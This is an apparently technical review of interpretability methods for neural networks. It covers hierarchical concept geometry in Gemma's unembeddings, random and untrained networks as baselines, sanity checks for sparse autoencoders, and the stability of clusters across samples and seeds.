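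The pattern was similar for verbs, for relations that span three levels of the hierarchy, and in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. It did not appear in Gemma-2B when the researchers centred the vectors but did not whiten them. This is consistent with their theory, which includes whitening, but it means that a researcher who measured ordinary angles between the unwhitened vectors would not find the right angles.

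### What the shuffled samples leave open

The parent and child samples still overlap, because each includes 70% of the words they have in common. A sharper test would estimate the parent from one half of the vocabulary and the child from the other. The calculated cosine for unrelated tokens would then be −0.53 instead of −0.21, making it easier to distinguish real structure from the effect of overlap.

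Word forms could also make unrelated groups look nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues include plurals and capitalised forms, so *dog*, *dogs*, *Dog* and *Dogs* may all be separate tokens in a group. If the sampling treats them separately, a 70% sample contains at least one of the four forms more than 99% of the time. The parent and child samples then cover almost the same nouns, although they share fewer tokens. In the extreme case where all four forms have the same vector, the calculated cosine for groups of unrelated nouns is −0.07, much closer to the result for real vectors. The published shuffle doesn't control for this, because it scatters the four forms over the vocabulary. Keeping each noun's forms together when sampling and shuffling would control for it.

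Comparing siblings avoids most of these problems, since *mammal* and *bird* have few words in common. In a shuffled vocabulary, the cosine between a child with n words and its parent with N words is √(n/N), so a child with a quarter of its parent's words has a cosine of 0.5 from overlap alone. Two siblings without shared words have a cosine of about 0. The heatmaps in the second version fit this pattern. Parents resemble their children with both the real and the shuffled vectors, but siblings resemble each other only with the real ones. This comparison and the held-out words are the best evidence in the paper that Gemma's unembedding vectors reflect the categories.

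### Hierarchy from word counts

Even if the geometry reflects meaning, its origin is still an open question. Park's theory derives the form of a concept vector from the requirement that adding it changes one concept and leaves others alone. Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that a much simpler cause is enough to produce the geometry: how often words appear near each other.

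They counted pairs of words within 16 positions of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. If P(i, j) is the resulting probability of the pair and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the two words, their measure of association is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

Each entry of M is 0 for two words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for two that do so twice as often, and never more than 2. Nava and Wyart then constructed word vectors whose dot products reproduce M as closely as possible, by keeping its 2,048 largest positive eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. This approximates what Word2Vec learns from the same text.

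The theory rests on the observation that association falls with distance in WordNet, where each step up or down the hierarchy counts as 1. The average is close to

f(distance) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

which gives 0.57 for a word and its parent, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.01 at a distance of four steps. A value of 0.57 corresponds to appearing together 1.8 times as often as chance, and 0.17 to 1.2 times as often. The decline also appears among pairs whose lowest common ancestor is at the same depth, so the level at which two words' branches meet doesn't account for it.

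Nava and Wyart prove that if M depends only on distance in a perfect binary tree, where each fork has two branches and all branches have the same depth, then its eigenvectors are of two kinds. Some give every word at the same level the same score. The others give equal and opposite scores to the two branches below one fork, and are 0 everywhere else. This follows from symmetry, because swapping the two branches at a fork doesn't change any distance and so doesn't change M.

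If f is also positive and decreasing, the largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector of the first kind, in which all scores have the same sign. The leading contrast for a fork high in the tree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast for a fork lower down, so the components run from coarse to fine.

A tree of seven words shows the order. *Organism* divides into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. The eigenvalues with the fitted f are as follows.

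| Eigenvalue | Scores |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | Same sign for all seven words |
| 2.71 | Plant words against animal words |
| 1.80 | *Flower* against *tree* |
| 1.80 | *Bird* against *fish* |
| 1.73 | Differences between levels |
| 1.20 | *Plant*, *bird* and *fish* against *animal*, *flower* and *tree* |
| 1.06 | Differences between levels |

The equal eigenvalues of the two lower forks distinguish this tree from a continuum. But in real data, noise mixes the eigenvectors of these equal eigenvalues, so comparing eigenvectors one at a time would be unreliable.

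### The alignment score and its two shuffles

Nava and Wyart therefore compare groups of eigenvectors. They take the k leading eigenvectors predicted by the tree and the k leading eigenvectors of the dot products among the actual word vectors. Their score is

g(k) = (1/k) × (sum of squared dot products between the two sets)

It measures how much of the predicted directions lies within the space of the observed ones, and equals 1 if the two sets span the same space. For a tree of 15 words, a random space of k dimensions scores k/15 on average, or 0.27 for k = 4. Adding up g(k) − k/15 for k from 1 to 15 gives the "alignment area", which is 0 on average for random spaces and 7 for a perfect match.

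They applied the score to binary trees of 15 words drawn from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each word at the top. They used only nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and that they could assign to one WordNet meaning, which left 11,735 words. Each word appears in only one form, so variants such as *dogs* and *Dog* can't inflate the result.

The first baseline permutes all the vectors among the 11,735 words, so any general similarity among animal words would be enough to beat it.

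The second baseline permutes the 15 vectors of a tree among its 15 positions, which keeps all the similarities within the tree and changes only their arrangement. This is a considerably harder test, because the vectors must both resemble one another and be in the right positions. The first predicted eigenvector has the same sign for every word, so any set of similar words will match it fairly well in any order.

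The Wikipedia vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors both scored above the two baselines. Replacing the exponential formula with a power law gave a similar result. The result also did not require whitening, unlike Park's right angles. Only 21 words in the sample had complete 15-word trees below them. With seven-word trees, the number rose to 144, and most of these also beat the second baseline.

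Neither shuffle tests every level of the hierarchy. Vectors that separated plants from animals but contained no finer distinctions could still score better than both shuffled versions, because shuffling would mix plants with animals. A researcher could test the lower levels by shuffling words only within the plant group and within the animal group.

The result is also much weaker inside the network. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma-2B and a small Llama model single words as prompts and recorded the activations in the middle layer. The alignment remained above both baselines but was far lower than for the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. Park's whitening procedure applies only to the final layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an open question. The dispute is therefore mostly about Gemma's unembedding vectors, and its outcome should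 not be assumed to hold for the model's internal activations.

### Does the geometry need a hierarchical mechanism?

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park's test of parent and child, with independent 70% samples for each concept. They ran it on Gemma's unembedding vectors and on artificial vectors derived from co-occurrence. The cosines were close to 0 for both sets of vectors, but not with random parents. They conclude that the right angles need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy.

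This conclusion is less direct than it sounds because Nava and Wyart tested artificial vectors, not the Wikipedia vectors. They calculated each dot product from the fitted formula f and the distance between two words in WordNet, so the entire tree came from WordNet and the text contributed only two fitted numbers. The test shows that nearly right angles follow if similarity declines smoothly with distance in a tree. It does not show that actual word counts, which vary a great deal around the average, would also produce them. Applying Park's test to the Wikipedia vectors would show whether they do.

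Even without noise, the artificial vectors are not exactly orthogonal, and the seven-word tree shows why. If the concept *animal* is the average of *animal*, *bird* and *fish*, its dot product is 1.04 with the word *animal* but only 0.90 with *bird*, because *animal* is closer to *bird* and *fish* than they are to each other. Park's theory requires these dot products to be equal, and the cosine for *bird* is −0.04 instead of 0. Such a deviation would be an imperfection under Park's theory, whereas the co-occurrence theory predicts it. Precisely comparing the deviations in Gemma with those in the artificial vectors could therefore favour one theory over the other.

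For now, the evidence supports the view that Gemma's unembedding vectors reflect WordNet's categories, since neither high dimension nor nested word lists can explain the similarity between siblings, the results on held-out words or the alignment with trees. The evidence does not show that training gave the model a special way of representing hierarchy. Nava and Wyart also claim that usefulness does not drive the geometry, but their results can't establish this. Their theory covers simple word vectors, not the training of a language model, and a model could still use a structure that comes from word counts.

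A better test would use words that WordNet places near one group of words but that usually appear in text with another. WordNet groups *whale* with *cow* and *dog*, but texts may well mention whales more often alongside fish. A researcher could collect many such cases and compare pairs of words that are equally associated in the training text but differ in their distance in the tree. If the unembedding vectors still matched the tree for those pairs, word association counts alone would not explain the match.

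## Random and untrained networks as baselines

A structure found in a trained network may not come from training. It may already be present in the inputs, or the architecture may impose it. The architecture imposed the two position groups among the animal names, for example, which were just as distinct in a copy of the network with random weights. To test for this, a researcher gives the same inputs to networks with the same architecture but random weights, repeats the whole analysis on each, and compares the results with those from the trained network.

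If the random networks score as high as the trained one, training isn't needed to explain the finding. If they score lower, training changed something, but the network may not have learned the categories in question.

### Why untrained networks have clusters

A short calculation shows why a ReLU layer, a common kind of layer, leaves the input's clusters largely intact when its weights are random. Each neuron takes the dot product of the input and its own weight vector w, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and two inputs x and y have length 1 and an angle θ between them.

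1. The neuron's outputs for x and y depend only on the part of w that lies in their plane. This part points in a uniformly random direction, and its squared length averages 2.
2. The neuron responds to both inputs only if this part is within 90° of each. That leaves a range of π − θ radians out of the full 2π.
3. If φ is its angle from x, the product of the two outputs is its squared length times cos φ cos(φ − θ). Averaging over all directions gives [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.
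4. When θ = 0, this average is ½, which is the mean squared output for a single input. Dividing by ½ gives the cosine between the two output vectors in a very wide layer:

new cosine = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

Cho and Saul introduced this function in 2009, and *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) describes its link to large networks with random weights. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher proved in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) that the formula also holds for any weight distribution that is the same in every direction. It holds approximately for most other independent weights with mean 0, unless a few coordinates dominate the inputs. Their simulated layers of 1,000 neurons followed the curve.

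The formula turns an angle of 60° into a cosine of 0.61 and an angle of 90° into 0.32. The slope of its numerator is −(π − θ) sin θ, which is negative for every angle between 0° and 180°, so the more similar of two pairs stays more similar. Inputs of equal length also give outputs of equal length, so their Euclidean distances keep their order too.

The merges made by single and complete linkage depend only on this order, so the layer changes the heights of the input's tree but not its branching. Average and Ward linkage depend on the distances themselves, so some of their merges can change.

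Shared word pieces can produce such clusters before any training. Suppose a model splits rare adverbs into a stem and *ly*, and represents each word by the average of its two pieces. If the piece vectors are random, two adverbs have a cosine of about 0.5 because they share a piece, while words without a shared piece have a cosine of about 0. The adverbs therefore form a cluster. The table gives the silhouette of the groups that share an ending as these vectors pass through very wide random layers.

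| Random layers | Cosine, shared ending | Cosine, no shared piece | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The groups are still present after all ten layers, but the silhouette falls by almost two thirds because every layer makes all the vectors more alike. Tsuchida and colleagues show that as depth increases, the layers approach a point where different inputs become indistinguishable. A trained network could therefore have a higher silhouette than a deep random one just by preserving the clusters already in the input. Computing the silhouette of the raw inputs as well would show whether this is the case.

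Centring the activations, by subtracting their mean vector, recovers some of the lost contrast. For inputs that are nearly at right angles, with a small cosine s, an expansion in *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data* (2018) implies that the outputs have a cosine of about 1/π + s/2. The constant 1/π comes from a component that all the outputs share. Centring removes it and brings the cosine back to about 0.73s, so this step can strongly affect how clustered a random network looks.

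Real layers have finite width, which adds random errors to the cosines and can reverse the order of two cosines that are close. Language models also contain attention, which the formula does not cover. But they add each layer's output to its input, which gives the input's structure another way to pass through the network. Dalvi and colleagues averaged the vectors of word pieces in BERT, so some of their grammatical clusters might appear in a random BERT too.

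### Choosing what to randomize

"Random network" can mean several things, and each version supports a different conclusion.

| Version | What it keeps from training | What a difference from the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at initialization | Nothing | Training mattered in some way |
| All weights redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | The scale of the weights | The arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their scale |
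| The same, but with the trained embeddings | Scale and embeddings | The layers added to, or preserved, what the embeddings contain |
| One block redrawn | Everything outside the block | The structure depends on that block |

The second version exists because training changes the size of the weights. If the initial weights are small, each layer adds little to its input, so the activations stay close to the embeddings. Larger random weights would move them further. Comparing a trained model with its initial weights, which are often available as its first checkpoint, cannot separate this effect from everything else training does.

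Keeping the trained embeddings makes sense when the claim is about the layers. If *dog* and *cat* are already close in the trained embeddings, their closeness in layer 10 is not evidence that the first ten layers group animals. But to test a claim that training created the group, the researcher has to randomize the embeddings too, because training also produced them. Randomizing a single block is harder to interpret, because the later blocks then receive inputs unlike any they received in training, and a cluster can disappear because the network has broken down in general.

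None of these random networks preserves the anisotropy of the trained activations. Matching the mean and variance of a weight matrix does not reproduce any dominant directions it has. A trained network can therefore have a higher silhouette score than any random one just because its activations form a more elongated cloud. A claim about learned clusters needs a Gaussian null with matched covariance to rule out this explanation, in addition to the random network.

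A single random network is also a poor baseline, as an experiment with very small networks shows. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) builds simplicial complexes from trained and untrained networks given the same inputs. These complexes generalise graphs by joining groups of points as well as pairs. The study used eight input sets, with three untrained networks for each. For one architecture, five of the 12 untrained complexes were larger than the trained one for the same inputs. Of all 24 untrained complexes, two had no links and three reached dimension four, as did four of the eight trained complexes. Depending on the seed, a researcher with one untrained network could have concluded that training creates the structure or that it destroys it. Even three untrained networks can't give a p-value below 0.25.

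### Random transformers with interpretable features

The best-known comparisons with random networks concern features learned by sparse autoencoders, not clusters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model at initialization and with two versions whose weights were redrawn at random, one of which kept the trained embeddings.

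One control kept the model's trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with a fresh Gaussian noise vector, so the word *Tuesday* entered the network as a different vector every time it occurred.

For each network, the researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of several layers and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it most. The model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature.

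In the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. The control's low score shows that the method does not give everything a high score. A random network does well because each token still has a consistent vector, so a feature can fire only on *Tuesday*, which is very easy to explain.

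Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how specific each feature is to one token. For each feature, they added up the activation on each token across the feature's top examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution over tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, so it separated the two where the interpretability score did not. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstract features, though, because the noise control had high entropy too. It is more informative to find a feature that fires on many different tokens and still has an explanation that predicts where it fires.

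Heap and colleagues also ran toy experiments to find out why the random networks did so well. Small random networks made their inputs easier to rebuild from a few features at a time, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The architecture may therefore add some of the apparent structure, as well as preserve structure already in the inputs. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

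A random network can also produce clusters that look interpretable, such as one containing 200 occurrences of *Tuesday*, which a human or a language model would label convincingly. Clusters from a random BERT would therefore be a stricter comparison than randomly assembled words for the BERT clusters that annotators judged meaningful. The entropy of the words in each cluster would help show whether the trained clusters capture more than repeated words. The overlap in Heap's scores does not show that trained and random activations have equally well-separated clusters, because the study did not measure separation.

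### Randomizing the autoencoder

A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the trained language model and constrained the autoencoder instead. The encoder determines how strongly each feature responds to an activation vector, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up its stored directions. Two versions fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The main experiments used activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

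The researchers report that their constrained baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on three tests of feature quality:

| Test | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: can a language model predict from an explanation where a feature fires? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing: how well do single features predict concepts such as sentiment? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing: does changing features alter one fact about a subject and leave others alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

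The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds because its features still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

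The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures. In one comparison, they reproduced 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for the trained autoencoder. With a frozen decoder, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a comparable trained autoencoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. On probing, however, the frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder both scored 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

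All the activations came from the trained model, so these results cannot show whether training gave Gemma its structure. They are relevant to studies that cluster the output of an auxiliary network, such as the one in which Li and colleagues found lobes of code and prose features. If code and prose occupy different regions of activation space, features with a frozen encoder might form the same lobes, which would then reflect the activations rather than the learned features. Katzy and colleagues could run a similar check by replacing the network that compresses their attention grids with a random one.

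### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The analysis did not correct for testing many locations, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper argues that a method that produces an explanation for a random network makes a comparable error. It proposes running every method on many randomized networks as well and ranking the real result among the random ones to get a Monte Carlo p-value.

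Its demonstrations use linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from activations. A probe can detect a property even when the activations form no clusters, but the choice of baseline matters for probes in the same way as for clusters. Each demonstration used 100 randomized networks for comparison.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized BERTs. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, especially since its advantage over the randomized networks grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the randomized networks. The paper notes that the other layers still contain this information, since much of it is available from the token embeddings and passes through random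 layers.

The third test measured whether Pythia-160M encodes the locations of places. Here the randomized networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and after the random blocks this fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to represent space beyond what the embeddings contain. But a network that only preserved the embeddings' 45% would also beat 38%, so the conclusion requires the trained layers to do better than the embeddings themselves.

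The paper also claims that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the test randomizes all the weights. This is too strong, because at a threshold of 0.05 up to one random network in 20 would still pass.

The paper sorts the problems of interpretability into four failure modes, and a random baseline addresses only some of them. The examples below apply these failure modes to clusters.

| Failure mode | Example for clusters | Does a random-network baseline help? |
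|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, seed or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests | Another set of sentences gives different clusters | Partly, by showing how much scores vary between random networks |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | A partition of a continuum | No, because it can fit the trained network badly and random ones worse |
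| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Three equidistant groups, with three equally good trees | No |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Clusters already in the inputs, reported as learned | Yes, for this example, but not for a claim that the network uses them |

The paper presents non-identifiability as the most fundamental of these problems. All three trees over the equidistant groups could beat every random network, so a low p-value would not help a researcher choose between them.

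### Clusters before and after training

ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier, is one of the few networks for which researchers have published clusters of both trained and untrained activations. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) analysed the trained version with 90,000 photographs from 300 categories. Their method estimates the density of activation vectors around each image from the distances to its k nearest neighbours. It treats each local peak of density as the centre of a cluster, and merges two peaks unless the density between them drops by more than sampling error would explain. With k = 30 and a tolerance of one standard error on each side, a peak would have to be about twice as dense as the lowest point on the densest path to its neighbour to remain separate. Unlike k-means, the method can return a single cluster.

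The input pixels formed two main peaks, roughly of light and dark images. By layer 34 of the trained network, there was only one peak. At layer 97 there were two again, this time mainly of animals and artefacts. Peaks for individual categories appeared only near the output. After layer 142, the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belonged to its own category rose from 0.10 to 0.72 within a few layers.

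*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents the same kind of analysis for a randomly initialized ResNet152. Every layer examined had roughly 50 to 100 peaks, and more than 85% of the images belonged to clusters of over 1,000 images. The untrained network had more peaks than the trained one in the first two blocks and far fewer after layer 142.

The number of clusters is therefore not enough to show learning, since it would make the untrained network look more organised in its early layers. The many small clusters near the output do seem to require training. The split between animals and artefacts could arise without it, because the two kinds of photograph also differ in colour and background. Measuring how well the untrained network's large clusters match those two categories would test this. Repeating the analysis with several random initializations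 would show how much the peak counts vary.

A simpler visual comparison could easily have missed the clusters in the untrained network. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) plotted the activations of a smaller untrained image network with UMAP and found no clusters. However, images of similar colour lay near each other, and this partly matched their categories, so a plot without visible gaps can still contain information about categories. The two results don't contradict each other, because the network and method differ from those used on ResNet152.

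### Objections to the random network as a null

One objection to random baselines is that a random network still performs computation. Convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels whatever their weights are. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) studied closure, the tendency to perceive fragments of a shape as a whole. An untrained network showed a weaker closure effect than the trained one, but it was still clearly above zero, which the study attributes to the architecture and initial weights. Heap and colleagues likewise accept that an autoencoder trained on a random network might be correctly describing a simple computation.

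The objection is sound, but it changes only the conclusion drawn from the test. A cluster that appears in both the trained and random networks is still a property of the trained network, and later layers may use it. The result only rules out the claim that training created the cluster. Researchers can report how much stronger the clustering is in the trained network than in the random ones, instead of giving an all-or-nothing verdict.

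The baseline can also be too strict, because learning often discards information. The trained ResNet152 removed the division between light and dark images. If a random network kept it, the trained network would score lower on brightness clusters. A one-sided test for higher scores would miss this effect of training, but a two-sided test, which also counts unusually low scores, would detect it.

In other cases, a random network is too easy a baseline to beat. Deep random layers blur the input's clusters, so a trained network can look more clustered just by preserving them. Training can also change the scale and anisotropy of the activations without creating any groups. Comparing the trained network with its raw inputs controls for the blurring, matching the scale of the weights controls for scale, and adding a Gaussian null controls for anisotropy.

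Comparisons with untrained networks do not show whether a network had to learn anything about the content of its data to form clusters. Filan and colleagues note that clusters in a network's weights could be a by-product of the training updates, or could form because they help the network to be accurate. To separate these explanations, they trained networks on images made of random pixels.

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, reports that networks trained without dropout succeeded in memorizing such images. After pruning, all of these networks had significantly clustered weights, about as clustered as those of networks that had learned to recognize clothing. Most of the networks trained with dropout failed to memorize the images and were no more clustered than expected by chance. A network that learns its task can therefore have clustered weights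 even when there are no meaningful categories to learn.

The same control would work for activations. A researcher could train one network on correctly labelled photographs and another on the same photographs with shuffled labels, then cluster the activations of both. If animals and artefacts separated only in the network trained on correct labels, that would be much better evidence of learned categories than a difference from random weights. Each control network needs a full training run, so this is practical mainly for small models.

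## Stability across samples, seeds and checkpoints

Clusters that appear only after training may still be an accident of one set of sentences or one training run. Researchers check for this by repeating the analysis on new sentences, on networks trained with other seeds, or on other checkpoints from the same run, and measuring how well the results agree. Disagreement is a serious problem for any claim of clusters, but agreement is harder to interpret because an algorithm can divide a cloud of points in the same place every time even when it contains no clusters.

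### An elongated cloud that gives the same clusters every time

The best new sample is a fresh set of sentences. If a researcher has only one set, a bootstrap creates others by drawing n items from the original n with replacement. On average, this leaves out 37% of the items and repeats some of the rest. Copies of an item are at distance zero, so they form meaningless tight clusters at the bottom of a dendrogram. Subsampling without replacement, such as taking 80% of the items each time, avoids this. The researcher can then use the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to compare two clusterings on the items that both subsamples contain.

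In a split-half test, the researcher clusters each half of the data separately, assigns each item in the first half to the nearest cluster centre from the second, and compares these labels with the first half's own clusters. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews both split-half tests and subsampling, and warns that very small subsamples can destroy the structure, while very large ones give nearly the same clusters each time, whatever the data.

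A single Gaussian cloud can pass these tests. Suppose 1,000 activation vectors in 2,048 dimensions form one cloud with half of its variance in one direction. K-means with two clusters cuts the cloud across that direction, near the middle, and we can estimate how far the cut moves between samples:

1. The cut lies halfway between the two cluster means. If the clusters stayed fixed, sampling error would move this halfway point by about 0.603/√n, measured in standard deviations along the long direction.
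2. Moving the cut also moves items between the clusters, which shifts the halfway point by a further 2/π, or 0.637, of the distance that the cut has moved.
3. The total error is therefore 0.603/(√n × (1 − 0.637)), or about 1.66/√n, which is 0.05 for 1,000 items.

The cuts from two independent samples are then about 0.06 apart, and only 2.4% of the items lie between them. The two clusterings agree on the other 97.6%, an ARI of about 0.91, even though there are no clusters. With 10,000 items, they agree on 99.3%.

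If the cloud had equal variance in every direction, separate samples would give cuts in unrelated directions and agreement would be close to chance. The high agreement therefore comes from the unequal variance. Stability supports a claim of clusters only if clusterings of the real activations are more stable than clusterings of simulated Gaussian data with the same covariance and number of items.

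### Why large samples tend to agree

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved a general version of this result in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006). K-means tries to minimise the squared distances between items and their cluster centres. Suppose exactly one partition of the whole population minimises these distances, and an algorithm always finds the best partition of its sample. As samples grow, the algorithm's partitions get closer to the population's best partition, so the partitions from two large samples also get closer to each other, whether or not the number of clusters is right.

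One of their examples is a line on which every position is equally likely, like the evenly spaced animal names. The best partition into k clusters cuts the line into k equal stretches, so k-means is stable for every k.

Another example has two separate groups, spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With three clusters, k-means has to split one of the groups. If the groups are the same size, splitting either one is equally good, and the result changes from sample to sample. If one group is slightly larger, splitting it is always better, so the three-cluster result becomes stable in large samples even though there are only two groups. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the symmetry of the data and is poorly suited to choosing the number of clusters.

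Von Luxburg later gave a more optimistic assessment, because k-means in practice often misses the best partition. It starts from random centres and can stop at different solutions. Suppose it is set to find three clusters in data with two well-separated Gaussian groups. Two of the starting centres may fall in either group, and the algorithm then splits that group. If each group is equally likely to be split, two runs disagree about half the time, which correctly suggests that three clusters are too many. With too few clusters, the result can be stable or unstable.

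This argument applies only when the clusters are compact and number about ten rather than a hundred, so it does not extend to the 1,000 clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found in each layer of BERT. Random starts also do not reveal that a split of the elongated cloud is artificial. K-means with two clusters has only one solution for points with a Gaussian distribution along a line, so in a large sample nearly every start leads to the same split.

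Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that a clustering must be stable if few items lie near its boundaries. The reverse does not hold, and they give examples of stable clusterings with many items near their boundaries. The elongated cloud is another example in large samples, where its cut is stable even though it runs through the densest part.

Disagreement between clusterings tends to grow with the number of clusters, even in data without clusters, so comparisons between different numbers of clusters need a correction. Von Luxburg describes dividing the measured instability by the instability of null data, which is often made by shuffling each dimension separately. But this shuffle can destroy the elongation that makes the clustering of a single cloud stable. Clusterings of the null data would then be much less stable than those of the real data, and a cloud without clusters would pass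 the test. Drawing the null data from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real data avoids this error.

### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering clusters many subsamples of the data and combines the results. The consensus value of two items is the share of runs that put them in the same cluster. *Specific breast cancer prognosis‐subtype distinctions based on DNA methylation patterns*, for example, applies k-means to a random 80% of the tumours in each run. Researchers display the consensus values in a grid, where blocks of values near 1, with values near 0 elsewhere, look like convincing evidence of clusters.

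The elongated cloud also produces two clean blocks in the grid. When each run uses 800 of the 1,000 items, the cut moves by only about 0.026 standard deviations between runs. About 2.7% of the items lie close enough to the middle to change sides in more than a tenth of the runs, so roughly 95% of all pairs have a consensus value below 0.1 or above 0.9.

In 2014, Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues systematically tested consensus clustering and found the same problem. The method divided simulated data with a single peak into apparently stable groups for a range of cluster numbers. On data with known clusters, the usual ways of reading the results often gave the wrong number. They proposed scoring results by the share of pairs with intermediate consensus values and comparing the score with that of null data that have the same correlations as the real data. The null data are essential because the elongated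 cloud would score only about 5%, which looks excellent without a comparison.

The method also requires a lot of computation for activations, since Dalvi's 210,000 tokens form about 22 billion pairs. *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* reduces the computation by clustering tiny random subsets of items and dimensions.

### Support for branches

For a tree, the researcher can count how often each branch reappears, with exactly the same set of items below one merge. The program pvclust (Suzuki and Shimodaira, 2006) draws dimensions instead of items with replacement, rebuilds the tree each time and records the share of trees that contain the branch. Because this share is a biased measure of support, pvclust repeats the process with larger and smaller numbers of dimensions and uses the trend to correct the bias. Researchers usually accept a branch if its corrected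 value is above 95%.

A branch can get full support even in data without groups. Suppose the points A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3 along a direction to which all 2,048 dimensions contribute equally. Every resample of the dimensions gives the same spacing between the points, so average linkage always joins A with B and C with D. Both pairs appear in every tree, although the points are nearly evenly spaced.

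If a branch depends on a single dimension, about 37% of the resamples omit that dimension, so the branch appears in only about 63% of the trees. Rotating the activation matrix could spread the same distinction across many dimensions, or concentrate a widely spread one in a single dimension, without changing any distance between items. The support value therefore measures how widely a distinction is spread across the network's dimensions. This is useful for some claims, but it does not show that the branch would reappear with new sentences. Both pvclust's correction and the resampling test of Bongiorno and colleagues also assume that the dimensions are independent.

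Resampling the items is more useful for the three equidistant groups of colours, tools and countries, because the pair that merges first changes between samples, so the false level of the tree gets low support. But if the true distances differ even slightly, a large enough sample will always join the same pair first. That branch reflects a real difference that is too small to matter, so the researcher should report the gap between the merge heights along with the support.

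### Comparing two trees

The Robinson–Foulds distance counts the branches that occur in only one of two trees. For the same four points, average linkage gives the branches AB and CD, and single linkage gives AB and ABC. CD and ABC each occur in only one tree, so the distance is 2 out of a possible 4.

This measure ignores merge heights and can exaggerate small changes. In a chain of 1,000 items, moving the lowest item to the top changes every branch, because each one used to contain that item. The distance reaches its maximum, although the other 999 items are still in the same order. In a large tree, arbitrary merges near the bottom can also outnumber the few broad branches that interest the researcher.

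Correlating the cophenetic distances of the two trees gives more weight to the high merges. For the average- and single-linkage trees of the four points, the correlation is 0.40. Adding a fifth point at 30 raises it above 0.999, just as this outlier inflated the correlation with the original distances.

A researcher can avoid both problems by cutting the two trees into the same number of clusters, calculating the ARI, and repeating this for several numbers of clusters. If the trees agree at 3 clusters but not at 30, only the broad branches are stable. As with partitions, the researcher also needs to run the same comparison on the matched null data.

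### Matching features from different seeds

Clusters of inputs are easy to compare across networks, because both networks process the same words or images. Neurons and features are harder to compare, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so neuron 17 in one need not correspond to neuron 17 in the other. Researchers usually pair neurons or features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

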